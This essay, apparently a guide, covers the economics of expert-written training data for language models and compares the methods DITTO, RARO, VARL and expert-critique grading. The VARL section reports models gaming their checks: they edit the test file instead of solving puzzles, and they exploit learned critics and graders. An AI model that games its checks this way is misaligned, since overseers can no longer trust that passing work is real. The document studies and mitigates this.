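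The advertised rate can also overstate what workers earn per hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers in Europe and the United States receive nothing for training, meetings or discussions with managers. One spent two hours preparing for a project that never came. An adviser paid $90 an hour who does two unpaid hours for every ten paid ones earns $75 an hour. The hours most likely to go unpaid are those spent reading the guidelines, so saving money this way directly discourages people from following them.

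Contracts may put off experts with valuable work of their own. Laura Kittel, an academic, told the Wall Street Journal that she read Mercor's contract as giving a client free use of her existing and future papers. She asked for a change, and Mercor's AI assistant refused. Mercor says the terms cover only material a worker chooses to use in a project. Even so, a developer who wants to use an adviser's old letters as demonstrations needs to offer terms the adviser trusts.

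Secrecy also makes the experts' work harder. Managers on these projects refer to "the client" and often don't say what the data are for. A writer who doesn't know whether her reader is a frightened founder or a business student can't decide how frank to be.

Better conditions may cost less than they seem to. Paying a team of 20 writers for four extra hours each to study the guidelines and ask questions would add $8,880, or about 3 per cent, to the cost of the 1,000 demonstrations. Cutting the time allowed for each task looks like it would save much more. At $111 an hour, the cut in hours that led the retail expert to use chatbots would reduce the cost of a task from $888 to $389.

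### Limits that money does not remove

Higher pay attracts more of the existing experts but doesn't quickly create new ones. It also has to compete with what they earn in their ordinary work. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works for Mercor, told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly rate matches what he earns as a physician. A laboratory can offer him more than a hospital would for his evenings, but if only 30 people in the world can demonstrate a behaviour well, demonstrations of it will stay scarce at almost any price.

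Writing demonstrations is also slow. According to Built In, a technology jobs site, most of Mercor's projects take 10 to 30 hours a week and last three to four weeks. One contractor therefore works 30 to 120 hours on a project, enough to write 15 to 60 demonstrations at two hours each. A set of 1,000 needs between 17 and 67 such writers, each of whom has to learn the guidelines. If only three people are good enough, and each can spare ten hours a week, the writing takes 67 weeks, by which time the developer may be training a different model.

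Covering the full range of expert work is harder still. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with the 18,797 work tasks in O*NET, a catalogue of American occupations, and finds that they cover 924 tasks, or about 5 per cent. The catalogue gives an idea of how much there would be to demonstrate, although the benchmarks are tests rather than training data. Five demonstrations of every task would cost about $26 million in pay for writers and reviewers, which a large laboratory could afford. But five demonstrations were enough for only one of the 135 cells left in the business-plan grid after merging. If every task needed a grid that large, the total would be 12.7 million demonstrations and almost 32 million hours of expert work, which would take all of Mercor's contractors about two years at their present rate. This is an overestimate because many tasks are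 simpler than advising a founder, but it covers only one country and one language.

Each additional language multiplies the number again. Translation helps with the arithmetic in the meal-kit reply but little else, because leases, food registration and the polite way to tell someone her business will fail vary by country. Pay also looks weakest for this work. Dagens PS cites a report by Svenska Yle, the Swedish-language service of Finland's public broadcaster, about a company that advertised for Swedish data labellers at €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. A model trained on the results could easily write fluent Swedish but be less candid than it is in English.

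Changes to the guidelines add further costs. If the developer had added her rule about users' commitments only after the experts had finished all 1,000 demonstrations, rechecking them at half an hour each would have cost $55,500. Rewriting and reviewing a fifth of them would have cost the same again, for a total of 40 per cent of the original budget. Scores are easier to update because someone can add a criterion to a shared rubric in minutes. The model still needs further training, but no expert has to rewrite anything.

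Finally, the available expert may be no better than the model, and then a demonstration isn't worth paying for. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he devises problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT, and has the answer in half an hour. Alice Chiao, a doctor who taught emergency medicine at Stanford and now works for Mercor, told Gold that models sometimes give answers she wouldn't have thought of. At other times she finds an answer misleading, alarmist or unsafe, and writes a better one.

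Models have not overtaken experts everywhere. Harvey LAB is a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys, in which graders assess finished documents such as memos. The best Harvey LAB score on the Mercor home page in November was 27.4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The same model scored 71.5 per cent on a similar test for accounting. Both scores leave room for improvement, but neither comes with a human score, so they don't show that a given lawyer could provide that improvement.

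A developer can cheaply test whether experts write better replies than the model. In one of Mercor's pilots, 25 business experts each complete a task and then rank five model attempts at it. A blind version would suit the meal-kit project. Advisers would write 40 replies, at two hours each, and three other advisers would compare every reply with the model's own, at ten minutes a comparison. This would take 100 hours and cost $11,100. If the judges prefer the model's replies or can't choose, the remaining $266,400 is better spent on something else.

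### How developers came to use less human writing

Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that they had set aside millions of third-party examples because a smaller number of better ones from their own contractors gave better results. They stopped collecting examples at 27,540. At $277.50 each, that many demonstrations would now cost $7.6 million, though Meta's contractors were not mostly specialists.

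Touvron and colleagues also stopped collecting demonstrations because, when they examined 180 examples by hand, they found that the trained model's responses were often as good as those people had written. So they moved most of the annotators from writing responses to comparing them, and collected over a million comparisons for their reward models. They add that even skilled annotators vary a lot, that a model trained on their writing also learns from the worst of it, and that such a model cannot do better than the best writers. All of this concerns general helpfulness, so it is poor evidence about writers chosen for one difficult behaviour.

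Nvidia went much further with Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. According to its technical report, models generated more than 98 per cent of the data used to align the model after pretraining. People annotated only about 20,000 items, half for SFT and half to record which responses they preferred. Nvidia used the preference data to train the reward model that judged and filtered the synthetic responses, so any mistake in how the reward model scored flattery, for example, could have spread through the synthetic data.

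*ALMA* (2024), from Yasunaga and colleagues at Meta, used only 9,000 human annotations: 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 judgements. The method started from the pretrained Llama 3, generated prompts and responses, scored the responses with a judge trained on the 4,000 judgements, and repeated this for ten rounds. The resulting model came close to Meta's official Llama 3 assistant on standard benchmarks. One of the main benchmarks, AlpacaEval, uses an LLM judge, so the result is stronger evidence of ordinary helpfulness than of qualities that such judges miss.

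OpenAI's deliberative alignment (Guan et al., 2024) needs no human-written responses for the behaviour it teaches. People write a safety policy. A model receives the relevant part of it with each prompt, reasons about how it applies, and answers. A judge model, also given the policy, filters out poor answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason from them unaided. A round of RL follows, using the same kind of judge. Guan and colleagues report that the resulting models were better at resisting attempts to trick them and refused fewer harmless requests.

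With this method, a late change to the guidelines requires computing time instead of $111,000 of expert work. But the policy has to define good behaviour. It is feasible to specify whether to explain how a poison works, but much harder to specify how an adviser should sound when she tells someone not to sign a lease. The judge is also an automatic scorer and has the same weaknesses as any other.

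More recent technical reports describe a similar division of labour, usually without giving a percentage. DeepSeek's report on V3 (December 2024) says that an earlier model wrote the responses for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and people checked them. Its report on R1 (2025) describes about 800,000 examples for SFT, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems with model-written solutions that had passed an automatic filter. Some of the rest came from the V3 data. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) also describes using the company's own models to generate responses, which people or other models then filtered. Anthropic's examples for *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) fit the same pattern.

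Over the same years, laboratories have spent more on experts. People now write a smaller share of training text partly because models produce so much of it, and partly because developers have given experts other work, such as writing rubrics, finding requests the model fails at, and deciding which of its responses are good.

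## Getting more from limited expert time

An expert who spends two hours on a reply produces one example for SFT. In that time, the model could write thousands of replies to the same prompt, and comparing them with the expert's would show what the model still does wrong. SFT doesn't use the model's replies, but four recent methods do. They train the model on its own responses and use experts' work to determine which of those responses become more likely.

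Training on the model's own text should also help with compounding errors. But something has to rank or grade the responses, which again gives the model a score to exploit.

### Ranking the expert's reply above the model's

DITTO, short for Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization, asks very little of the expert. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, assume that whatever the expert wrote is better than whatever the model writes. This gives them a large supply of comparisons that nobody has to make by hand:

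1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations with SFT.
2. Have the current model write several replies to each demonstrated prompt.
3. Form pairs of a better and a worse reply. In 70 per cent of the pairs, the expert's reply beats one by the current model. In 20 per cent it beats one by an earlier version of the model, and in the remaining 10 per cent a later version's reply beats an earlier version's.
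4. Train on the pairs with DPO, and repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

With seven demonstrations and ten model replies to each prompt, every round adds 70 pairs in which the expert's demonstration is ranked above the model's reply. After four rounds there are 280 of these pairs, and another 4,200 possible pairs of replies from different versions of the model, but all the information about what the expert wants still comes from the seven demonstrations.

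For a better reply y^w and a worse reply y^l, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π_ref is the model after step 1, and α controls how strongly training holds the model near it. Both ratios start at one, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the expert's reply becomes ten times as probable and the model's own reply a tenth as probable, the loss at α = 0.1 falls to 0.49.

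SFT only raises the probability of the expert's reply, while DPO also lowers the probability of the model's own reply, which is useful when the model's habits are the problem. If the model keeps opening its replies to founders with a compliment and the adviser never does, training on the pairs makes the compliment less likely, even though nobody has listed it as a fault.

Shaikh and colleagues tested this on 20 authors of emails, blog posts and news articles, with seven texts by each author for training. They trained Mistral 7B, a small instruction-following model. GPT-4 then judged which of two outputs was more like a held-out text by the same author. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails as demonstrations, then compared the methods' emails for two new tasks without knowing which method wrote which. The figures are the percentage of comparisons each method won.

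| Method | Emails and blog posts, judged by GPT-4 | News articles, judged by GPT-4 | Emails, judged by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user had refined | – | – | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

The lead over GPT-4 with demonstrations was not statistically significant on emails and blog posts. The users' judgments are better evidence, although there were only 320. Many users were doctoral students with prompting experience, yet their prompts did worse than four examples of what they wanted. When writing the examples, users could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it.

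Most of DITTO's benefit depended on collecting fresh replies from the model during training. In a test on emails and blog posts, its win rate was 70.1 per cent. This fell to 57.3 per cent when the researchers collected replies only once, at the start, and to 45.8 per cent when they replaced the reference model after every round. Using three demonstrations instead of one improved results by about 12 per cent, while using seven instead of one improved them by only about 15 per cent. Training for more than six rounds made the model worse, probably through overfitting.

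Shaikh and colleagues also report that a demonstration used this way was as useful as roughly ten pairwise preferences from the same user. For an email, writing one demonstration is faster than making ten comparisons. For business plans, where a demonstration takes two hours and a comparison ten minutes, the demonstration would lose this advantage, since ten comparisons would take only 100 minutes.

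The method needs a model that already follows instructions and an expert who writes better than it does. If advisers' replies are no better than the model's, half of the pairs will rank the worse reply higher. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO will surpass the demonstrator when there is enough room for improvement and the trained policy is close enough to the best one. But their experiments measured whether the model sounded like a particular person, so they don't show whether a handful of demonstrations can teach a model which flaw in a business plan to report.

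### Inferring a reward from experts' answers

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the reward explicit, whereas DITTO leaves it implicit because DPO works directly on the probabilities. Inverse RL starts with expert behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be close to the best possible. This is the reverse of ordinary RL, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2000 and credits two methods from 2016 and 2017, GAIL and AIRL, with establishing an adversarial form for control tasks. In that form, one model learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner earns reward when its behaviour passes for the expert's.

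*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) adapted this to language models that reason in writing before they answer. An adviser's reply to the meal-kit founder contains her conclusions but not the calculations behind them. A developer using SFT on the adviser's reply alone would want to raise its total probability over every line of reasoning that could precede it, but there are far too many to add up. The paper's method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), avoids this sum by learning a reward for the final answer, so the model can use any reasoning that leads to answers like the expert's.

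The reward r, with adjustable numbers ψ, changes in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}\big[\nabla_\psi r_\psi(a,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model answers}}\big[\nabla_\psi r_\psi(a,q)\big]\Big)$$

where q is a question and a is an answer. Each update raises the reward for experts' answers and lowers it for the model's. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the experts', the two averages cancel and the reward stops changing.

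In practice, the reward comes from a critic, which is the same language model under a different prompt. The critic sees a question with two answers, one by an expert and one by the policy, reasons about them, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. RL trains both roles at once, with these rewards for the mathematical tasks:

| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
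|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

A critic that identifies the expert's answer with probability p receives an average reward of p for choosing an answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should choose only when p is above 0.55. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess. The policy would then receive 1 for one good answer and 0 for another equally good one, and training would treat this chance difference as a difference in quality. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie roughly 70 per cent of the time. Removing the tie option lowered a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 41.3 to 38.6 per cent.

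Too many ties are also a problem, since a policy that earns 0.6 for every output has nothing to learn from. When Cai and colleagues had the critic give its verdict without reasoning first, it called every pair a tie, and the policy stopped improving.

The critic is a learned score, and the policy exploited it by cycling through a few tricks, returning to old ones that the critic no longer detected. To prevent this, the researchers kept all past answers and drew half of the critic's training pairs from them. When they removed this replay buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output only ties.

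Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations for the 131,000 problems. DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write, for each one, a prompt that the poem might answer. GPT-5 also judged the results by choosing between the model's poem and the poet's.

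| Training | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B model | DeepMath accuracy, 7B model | Poems preferred to the poet's, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO with experts' answers as winners, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO did much better than SFT on all three tasks and came close to RL with a verifier on Countdown. Its accuracy on Countdown also rose with more room to reason, from 33.1 per cent with 256 tokens to 61.3 per cent with 4,096. The SFT model stayed at 40.7 per cent throughout because it had learned to answer without searching. The DPO baseline's poor results only hint that ranking expert answers above the model's works less well for reasoning than for style, because the baseline lacks DITTO's replay and comparisons between model versions.

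The poetry result is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 judged the poems instead of a person, and it still preferred the poet's in most comparisons. Rewards also oscillated during this training run. Tournament results suggest that the critic learned less about poems than about mathematics. Using the critic to choose the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from about 58 to 68 per cent. The same method left that model's win rate in poetry at 25 per cent, though the 3B model gained a few points. Cai and colleagues say it is hard to extract a stable, readable rubric from a critic, so a developer couldn't easily find out why.

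RARO doesn't require a verifier, preferences or reasoning written by experts, but its experiments used a large number of demonstrations. A set of 675 replies to business plans is less than 2 per cent of the size of the poetry collection, and commissioning 40,000 replies at the earlier price would cost $11.1 million. The method therefore suits expert writing that already exists, such as a firm's archive of letters to clients. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* proposes a newer method, RAL, that also learns only from reference answers. RAL gives continuous rewards, while RARO's critic can return only three verdicts.

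### Multiplying a verifier's result by a discriminator's

RARO does without a verifier even where one exists, and on DeepMath it ended up almost nine points behind the model that had one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, keep the verifier and use demonstrations for what it can't check. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), gives a response the reward

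$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes the verifier}\,]\cdot D\big(\phi(y),x\big)$$

The first factor is one or zero. The discriminator D, a model trained alongside the policy, estimates the probability that a response came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. The feature map φ determines which parts or properties of the response D receives as input.

For the meal-kit plan, the verifier would check for £240,000, and the discriminator would estimate whether an adviser wrote the reply. A reply would score 0 if the figure was wrong, even if it read like an adviser's. Otherwise, it might score 0.1 if it read like a chatbot's and 0.7 if it read like an adviser's.

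#### How the discriminator discourages overused features

Suppose that, for a given prompt, a feature appears in a share h of the demonstrations and a share m of the policy's responses. For a response with that feature, the ideal discriminator's estimate is

$$D^*=\frac{h}{h+m}$$

In one of the experiments below, a model trained only on a judge's verdicts gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with about 10 per cent of the human stories. Ignoring differences between prompts, an ideal discriminator that saw only the tone would give an ominous story a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, of being written by a human. That probability would rise to 0.5 if the model's share of ominous stories fell to 10 per cent, and to 0.83 if the share fell to 2 per cent. The reward therefore pushes the model to be ominous about as often as people are, whereas a rubric criterion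 that penalised an ominous tone would push it towards never being ominous.

The reward is the probability itself because the logarithm of D/(1 − D), a common alternative, could let a model raise its average reward by failing more often. The logarithm's average is negative whenever the policy's responses differ from the demonstrations, while a failed response earns zero.

#### What the feature map leaves in

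In bug fixing, φ only removes the model's reasoning, so the discriminator compares finished programs. For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, writes a short description of the plot, style and tone, and the discriminator receives this description instead of the story. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. Story length then fluctuated during training, and the stories earned lower rewards.

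A feature map, like a rubric, requires someone to decide which qualities matter. But it only names the qualities to compare, and the demonstrations supply the standard. For business advice, the map might cover the order of the points, the recommended next step and how firmly the reply states the problem, but the developer wouldn't have to specify how firm the reply should be.

To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong or losing what it had learned earlier, the researchers trained it only on responses that had passed the verifier, stopped updating it while its accuracy was above 80 per cent, and mixed old responses with new ones. They say these steps reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

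#### Bug fixing, stories and a flawed verifier

The bug-fixing data contained 22,000 faulty programs from programming contests, with human corrections. VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 50 to 65 per cent, about the same as RL with the tests alone. The model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as people's. SFT and training on the discriminator's estimate without the tests also produced small edits, but these often didn't fix the bug. The demonstrations evidently gave much clearer information about how large a correction should be than about whether it was right.

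No verifier exists for stories, so Damani and colleagues used an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge whether the model's story was better than a human one. The demonstrations were 25,000 highly rated stories from Reddit, and GPT-5.5 judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent. RL on Gemini's verdicts alone did slightly better, but GPT-5.5 classed about 30 per cent of its stories as overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. SFT lowered the win rate because its stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Readers might well prefer VARL's more varied stories to those from RL alone, but Damani and colleagues did not ask any readers to compare them.

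In the third task, the model could cheat the verifier. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checked the solution, so it could pass by rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the 15,000 demonstrations and cheated in a tenth of them. The discriminator was therefore estimating whether o4-mini had written a response.

RL on this verifier soon led the model to stop doing the arithmetic and edit the test instead. Even when RL started from the SFT model and penalised the model for moving away from it, the cheating rate stayed above 96 per cent at every penalty strength tested. A response that cheats can reuse most of the SFT model's words, so the KL penalty, which is applied token by token, is small. VARL reduced cheating to 1 per cent and raised true accuracy from 20 to about 60 per cent, close to that of a model trained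 with tests it couldn't change. SFT seldom led to cheating, but it barely improved accuracy.

Multiplying the two signals was important here. If the discriminator scores an attempt that edits the test at 0.02 and an honest but wrong attempt at 0.6, adding the verifier's result gives the cheating attempt 1.02 and the honest one 0.6. Multiplying gives them 0.02 and 0, so cheating gains almost nothing. In bug fixing, where the two signals seldom conflict, adding worked about as well.

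Cheating rose briefly around step 30 before it fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise it once it became common. This may be right, but by the formula above, an ideal discriminator would not discourage cheating that was rarer than in the demonstrations, where the rate was 10 per cent, so the formula does not explain a rate as low as 1 per cent. Perhaps the model's way of cheating looked different from o4-mini's.

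If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the discriminator would presumably have favoured cheating. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that reward-learning methods can inherit the demonstrators' biases and systematic errors. For example, if most advisers forget to mention tax, a reply that mentions it will look less like an adviser's.

VARL needs something a verifier can check and a well-chosen feature map. On present evidence, it also needs tens of thousands of demonstrations. Damani and colleagues leave smaller sets of demonstrations and noisy verifiers to future work.

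### Spending expert time on written criticism

An expert can also help by judging responses instead of writing demonstrations. Ye and Benton study the case where experts can judge responses well but can't judge enough of them for RL, in the same experiments that supplied the correlation formula for checking a score. They train a weaker model to grade as the expert does, and update it whenever the policy has learned to exploit it.

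The "expert" was again a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Both wrote a detailed critique of each piece, then scored it out of 100. The weaker grader started as a copy of the model it was training.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained the models directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They express every other result as the share of this gap that a method recovered:

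$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{score reached}-\text{starting score}}{\text{score from direct expert grading}-\text{starting score}}$$

Recovering 80 per cent of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points.

#### Updating the grader by fine-tuning

In the more successful version of the loop, the expert's critiques serve as demonstrations of grading:

1. The expert critiques and scores several thousand of the model's responses.
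2. SFT trains the weaker grader to reproduce the critiques and scores.
3. RL trains the model on the grader's scores for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert assesses new responses from the updated model, SFT updates the grader on them, and RL continues.

The first batch of critiques has to be large, because fine-tuning on only a few lowered the grader's agreement with the expert.

#### Updating the grader by prompting

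The other version changes the grader's instructions instead of its parameters. For stories, the expert model wrote 20 candidate rubrics, each based on ten assessed responses. Ye and Benton used 800 further assessments to measure how well the grader agreed with the expert under each rubric, and averaged the scores from the best three. Every 50 training steps, they used another 100 assessments to check whether the expert's score had fallen. When it had clearly fallen, they collected new feedback and wrote new rubrics.

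| What the weaker grader received | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the expert's feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 assessments, plus 1,500 for each update | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 20,000 assessments, plus 10,000 for each update | 100% | – |

For stories, the rubrics took about 3,000 assessments, 50 times fewer than direct grading. The 80 per cent result took up to 20 times fewer assessments than direct grading, and full recovery took three times fewer. For plans, fine-tuning achieved full recovery with ten times fewer assessments than direct grading.

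Rubrics needed little expert time, but almost all of the improvement came in the first round, and for research plans they did no better than the expert's original instructions. Most of the assessments were used to choose rubrics and watch for over-optimisation, so very little of the expert's effort went into teaching the grader. Putting whole graded examples in the grader's prompt was usually worse, because the model learned to exploit the grader sooner. Choosing the most puzzling responses for the expert to assess made no difference.

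#### Numbers without words

Ye and Benton also trained a grader to predict only the expert's scores, using as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again, but within 200 steps the model was over-optimising again. Graders trained on 3,000 full assessments resisted over-optimisation much better than this one, which was trained on 20,000 scores.

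The researchers then did the reverse and withheld the scores. They gave the grader the expert's comments on a story, and it wrote its own assessment, including a score. After discarding assessments that referred to the comments, they trained the grader to produce the rest without the comments. This closed about 80 per cent of the gap, as much as the same number of full assessments did. A business adviser could therefore leave out the scores and write only what is wrong with a reply, which most people find easier than choosing between a score of 71 and one of 74.

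However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the expert's words. The grader that predicted scores also wrote no reasoning first, and that alone may have made it easier to exploit.

Criticism collected late in a training run stays useful if the run is repeated. Ye and Benton retrained the original Qwen3-8B with graders from different stages. The grader that had seen only the original model's stories did not recover the full gap, but graders that had been updated once or twice did. A developer who repeats a run from the same starting model may therefore need little new feedback.

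All of these results come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Opus also judged the outcome, so the results show that the loop can transfer a grader's standards with little effort from the grader, but they don't show whether those standards are good. Training directly on Opus's scores eventually made the responses collapse into a narrow pattern, and the researchers had to stop the runs by hand. A human expert has limited patience and probably writes shorter comments than Opus. Of the runs that recovered 80 per cent of the gap for stories, the one with the fewest critiques would have needed about 7,500. At ten minutes each, which is quick for a careful critique, that is 1,250 hours, half the time needed to write and review 1,000 demonstrations.

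### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What the expert supplies | What the model can still exploit | What an LLM judge measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Four to seven demonstrations | Accidental features of a few texts | Resemblance to an author; users judged the emails |
| RARO | 40,000 to 131,000 answers | Tricks that the critic has not met or has forgotten | Poetry; programs checked the arithmetic and mathematics |
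| VARL | 15,000 to 25,000 demonstrations, alongside a verifier | Faults that pass the verifier and that the feature map leaves out | Stories; programs checked the bug fixes and puzzles |
| Ye and Benton | Several thousand written critiques | The grader's errors between updates, and the expert's own blind spots | All results |

The flattering reply that gave the right revenue figure and then told the founder to sign the lease shows how the exploits differ between methods. If the model wrote a similar reply during training, DITTO would make such replies less likely, because it would rank the adviser's reply higher. RARO's critic would compare the two replies and probably pick the adviser's. Under VARL, the flattering reply would pass the verifier, and its reward would then depend on the feature map. If the map covered tone but omitted the recommended next step, a more soberly worded version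 could still be rewarded. With written feedback, an adviser who came across the reply could say what was wrong in one sentence, but the model might produce many more like it before the next update.

The 16 email writers are the only people who judged open-ended writing in any of the four studies. Shaikh and colleagues expected GPT-4, as a judge, to favour text like its own. That bias would have helped the methods that DITTO beat, so DITTO's other results are less vulnerable to an LLM judge's biases than they seem. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the judged results for RARO, VARL and written feedback. Their gains on stories, poems and research plans show that a strong language model preferred the new responses to the old ones, but it is unknown whether poets or scientists would agree.

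### Choosing between them and plain SFT

SFT should come first because it takes little compute, gives the model no learned reward to exploit, and is DITTO's first step anyway. If experts can't tell the resulting model's replies from their own, or have no preference between them, the developer has no reason to go beyond SFT.

When the model's replies are sound but still read like a chatbot's, DITTO is a good next step because it needs no more expert time. It suits condolence letters, brand voice and personal correspondence, where the model mostly has to stop writing in its default style. It is a poor choice where the model already writes as well as the expert.

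If part of the behaviour has a checkable answer, the developer should use a verifier for that part, whatever other methods she uses. VARL is worth considering when RL on the verifier alone produces correct responses that people don't want, and when there are thousands of demonstrations to compare them with. With only a few hundred, the discriminator might memorise them and classify anything else as model-written. RARO is suitable when there is a large archive of good answers to questions that require reasoning, and no program can check those answers. Both methods require a team that can manage an unstable training run.

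Written feedback is the best option when experts are better at judging responses than writing them, or when the model's responses are already about as good as theirs. This may be true of research plans, although they are also hard to judge. The developer has to keep experts available throughout training, because their first comments cover only the original model's mistakes.

A project with 675 demonstrations of business advice has more than DITTO, which used at most seven for each writer, and fewer than VARL and RARO, which used at least 15,000. Results at one scale may not carry over to another: SPIN, a method similar to DITTO but designed for thousands of demonstrations, did worse than plain SFT when it had only seven. On this evidence, the developer should train with SFT on all 675 and use a verifier or a calculator for the totals. She can then try DITTO's pairs on the same demonstrations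 and keep the result only if advisers prefer its replies. If the model still reports the wrong flaw, the advisers' remaining time is better used explaining, reply by reply, what it should have noticed.

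## Testing the trained model when no score can be trusted

By this stage the developer may have two or three candidates, such as the SFT model and a version trained further on DITTO's pairs. She has to decide whether any is better than the model her users already have. The agreement tests she ran before training showed which scorers she can't rely on, so people will have to read the replies.

### The acceptance test

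In an acceptance test, experts read a prompt with two replies, one from the new model and one from the model it would replace, and choose the better reply. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used a similar design to compare models' work with that of professionals on 220 tasks. Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request and its files, ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

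The model must be tested on new prompts. The developer can use business plans held back before the writing began, but plans that founders sent after training are better because nobody could have shaped the demonstrations to suit them. The judges should be advisers who wrote none of the demonstrations, since a writer may favour the new model's replies if she recognises her own phrases in them. A program should choose at random which reply appears first.

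Removing the labels doesn't fully hide which model wrote a reply. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The developer can ask the advisers afterwards to guess which replies came from the new model. If only those who guessed correctly preferred the new model's replies, she should doubt the result.

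Graders' written reasons show what to fix in a model. In GDPval, most of the models lost mainly because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and layout, among other things, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Some prompts should describe situations the demonstrations never covered, such as a charity's budget or a loan from the founder's parents, and the developer should report the results for these prompts separately.

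She also has to decide in advance how to count ties. GDPval's headline figures combine wins and ties. If a new model wins 40 per cent of comparisons, loses 40 per cent and ties the rest, its win-or-tie rate is 60 per cent, even though it loses as often as it wins. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50 per cent.

### How many comparisons the test needs

If the new model is no better than the old one, it should win half the comparisons. To tell a true win rate of p from 50 per cent, the number of comparisons needed is about

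$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from accepting the usual 5 per cent risk of finding a difference, in either direction, where none exists. The 0.84 comes from requiring an 80 per cent chance, known as the power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41, or 1.39, and dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194. The new model would then have to win about 111 of the 194 comparisons. A true win rate of 70 per cent needs 47 comparisons, and one of 55 per cent needs about 780.

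The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, and repeated judgements by one reader are not. An adviser who dislikes blunt openings will dislike them in all 20 of her comparisons, so her twentieth verdict says little that the first 19 didn't. If each reader makes m comparisons, and any two verdicts by the same reader have a correlation of ρ, then N comparisons are worth only

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

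independent ones. The table assumes ρ = 0.1. With an overall win rate of 60 per cent, that means most advisers would individually choose the new model between 45 and 75 per cent of the time. It also assumes that a comparison with a written reason takes 15 minutes.

| Advisers | Comparisons each | Total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 | 1 | 194 | 49 |
| 55 | 5 | 275 | 69 |
| 40 | 9 | 360 | 90 |
| 30 | 17 | 510 | 128 |
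| 20 | 291 | 5,820 | 1,455 |

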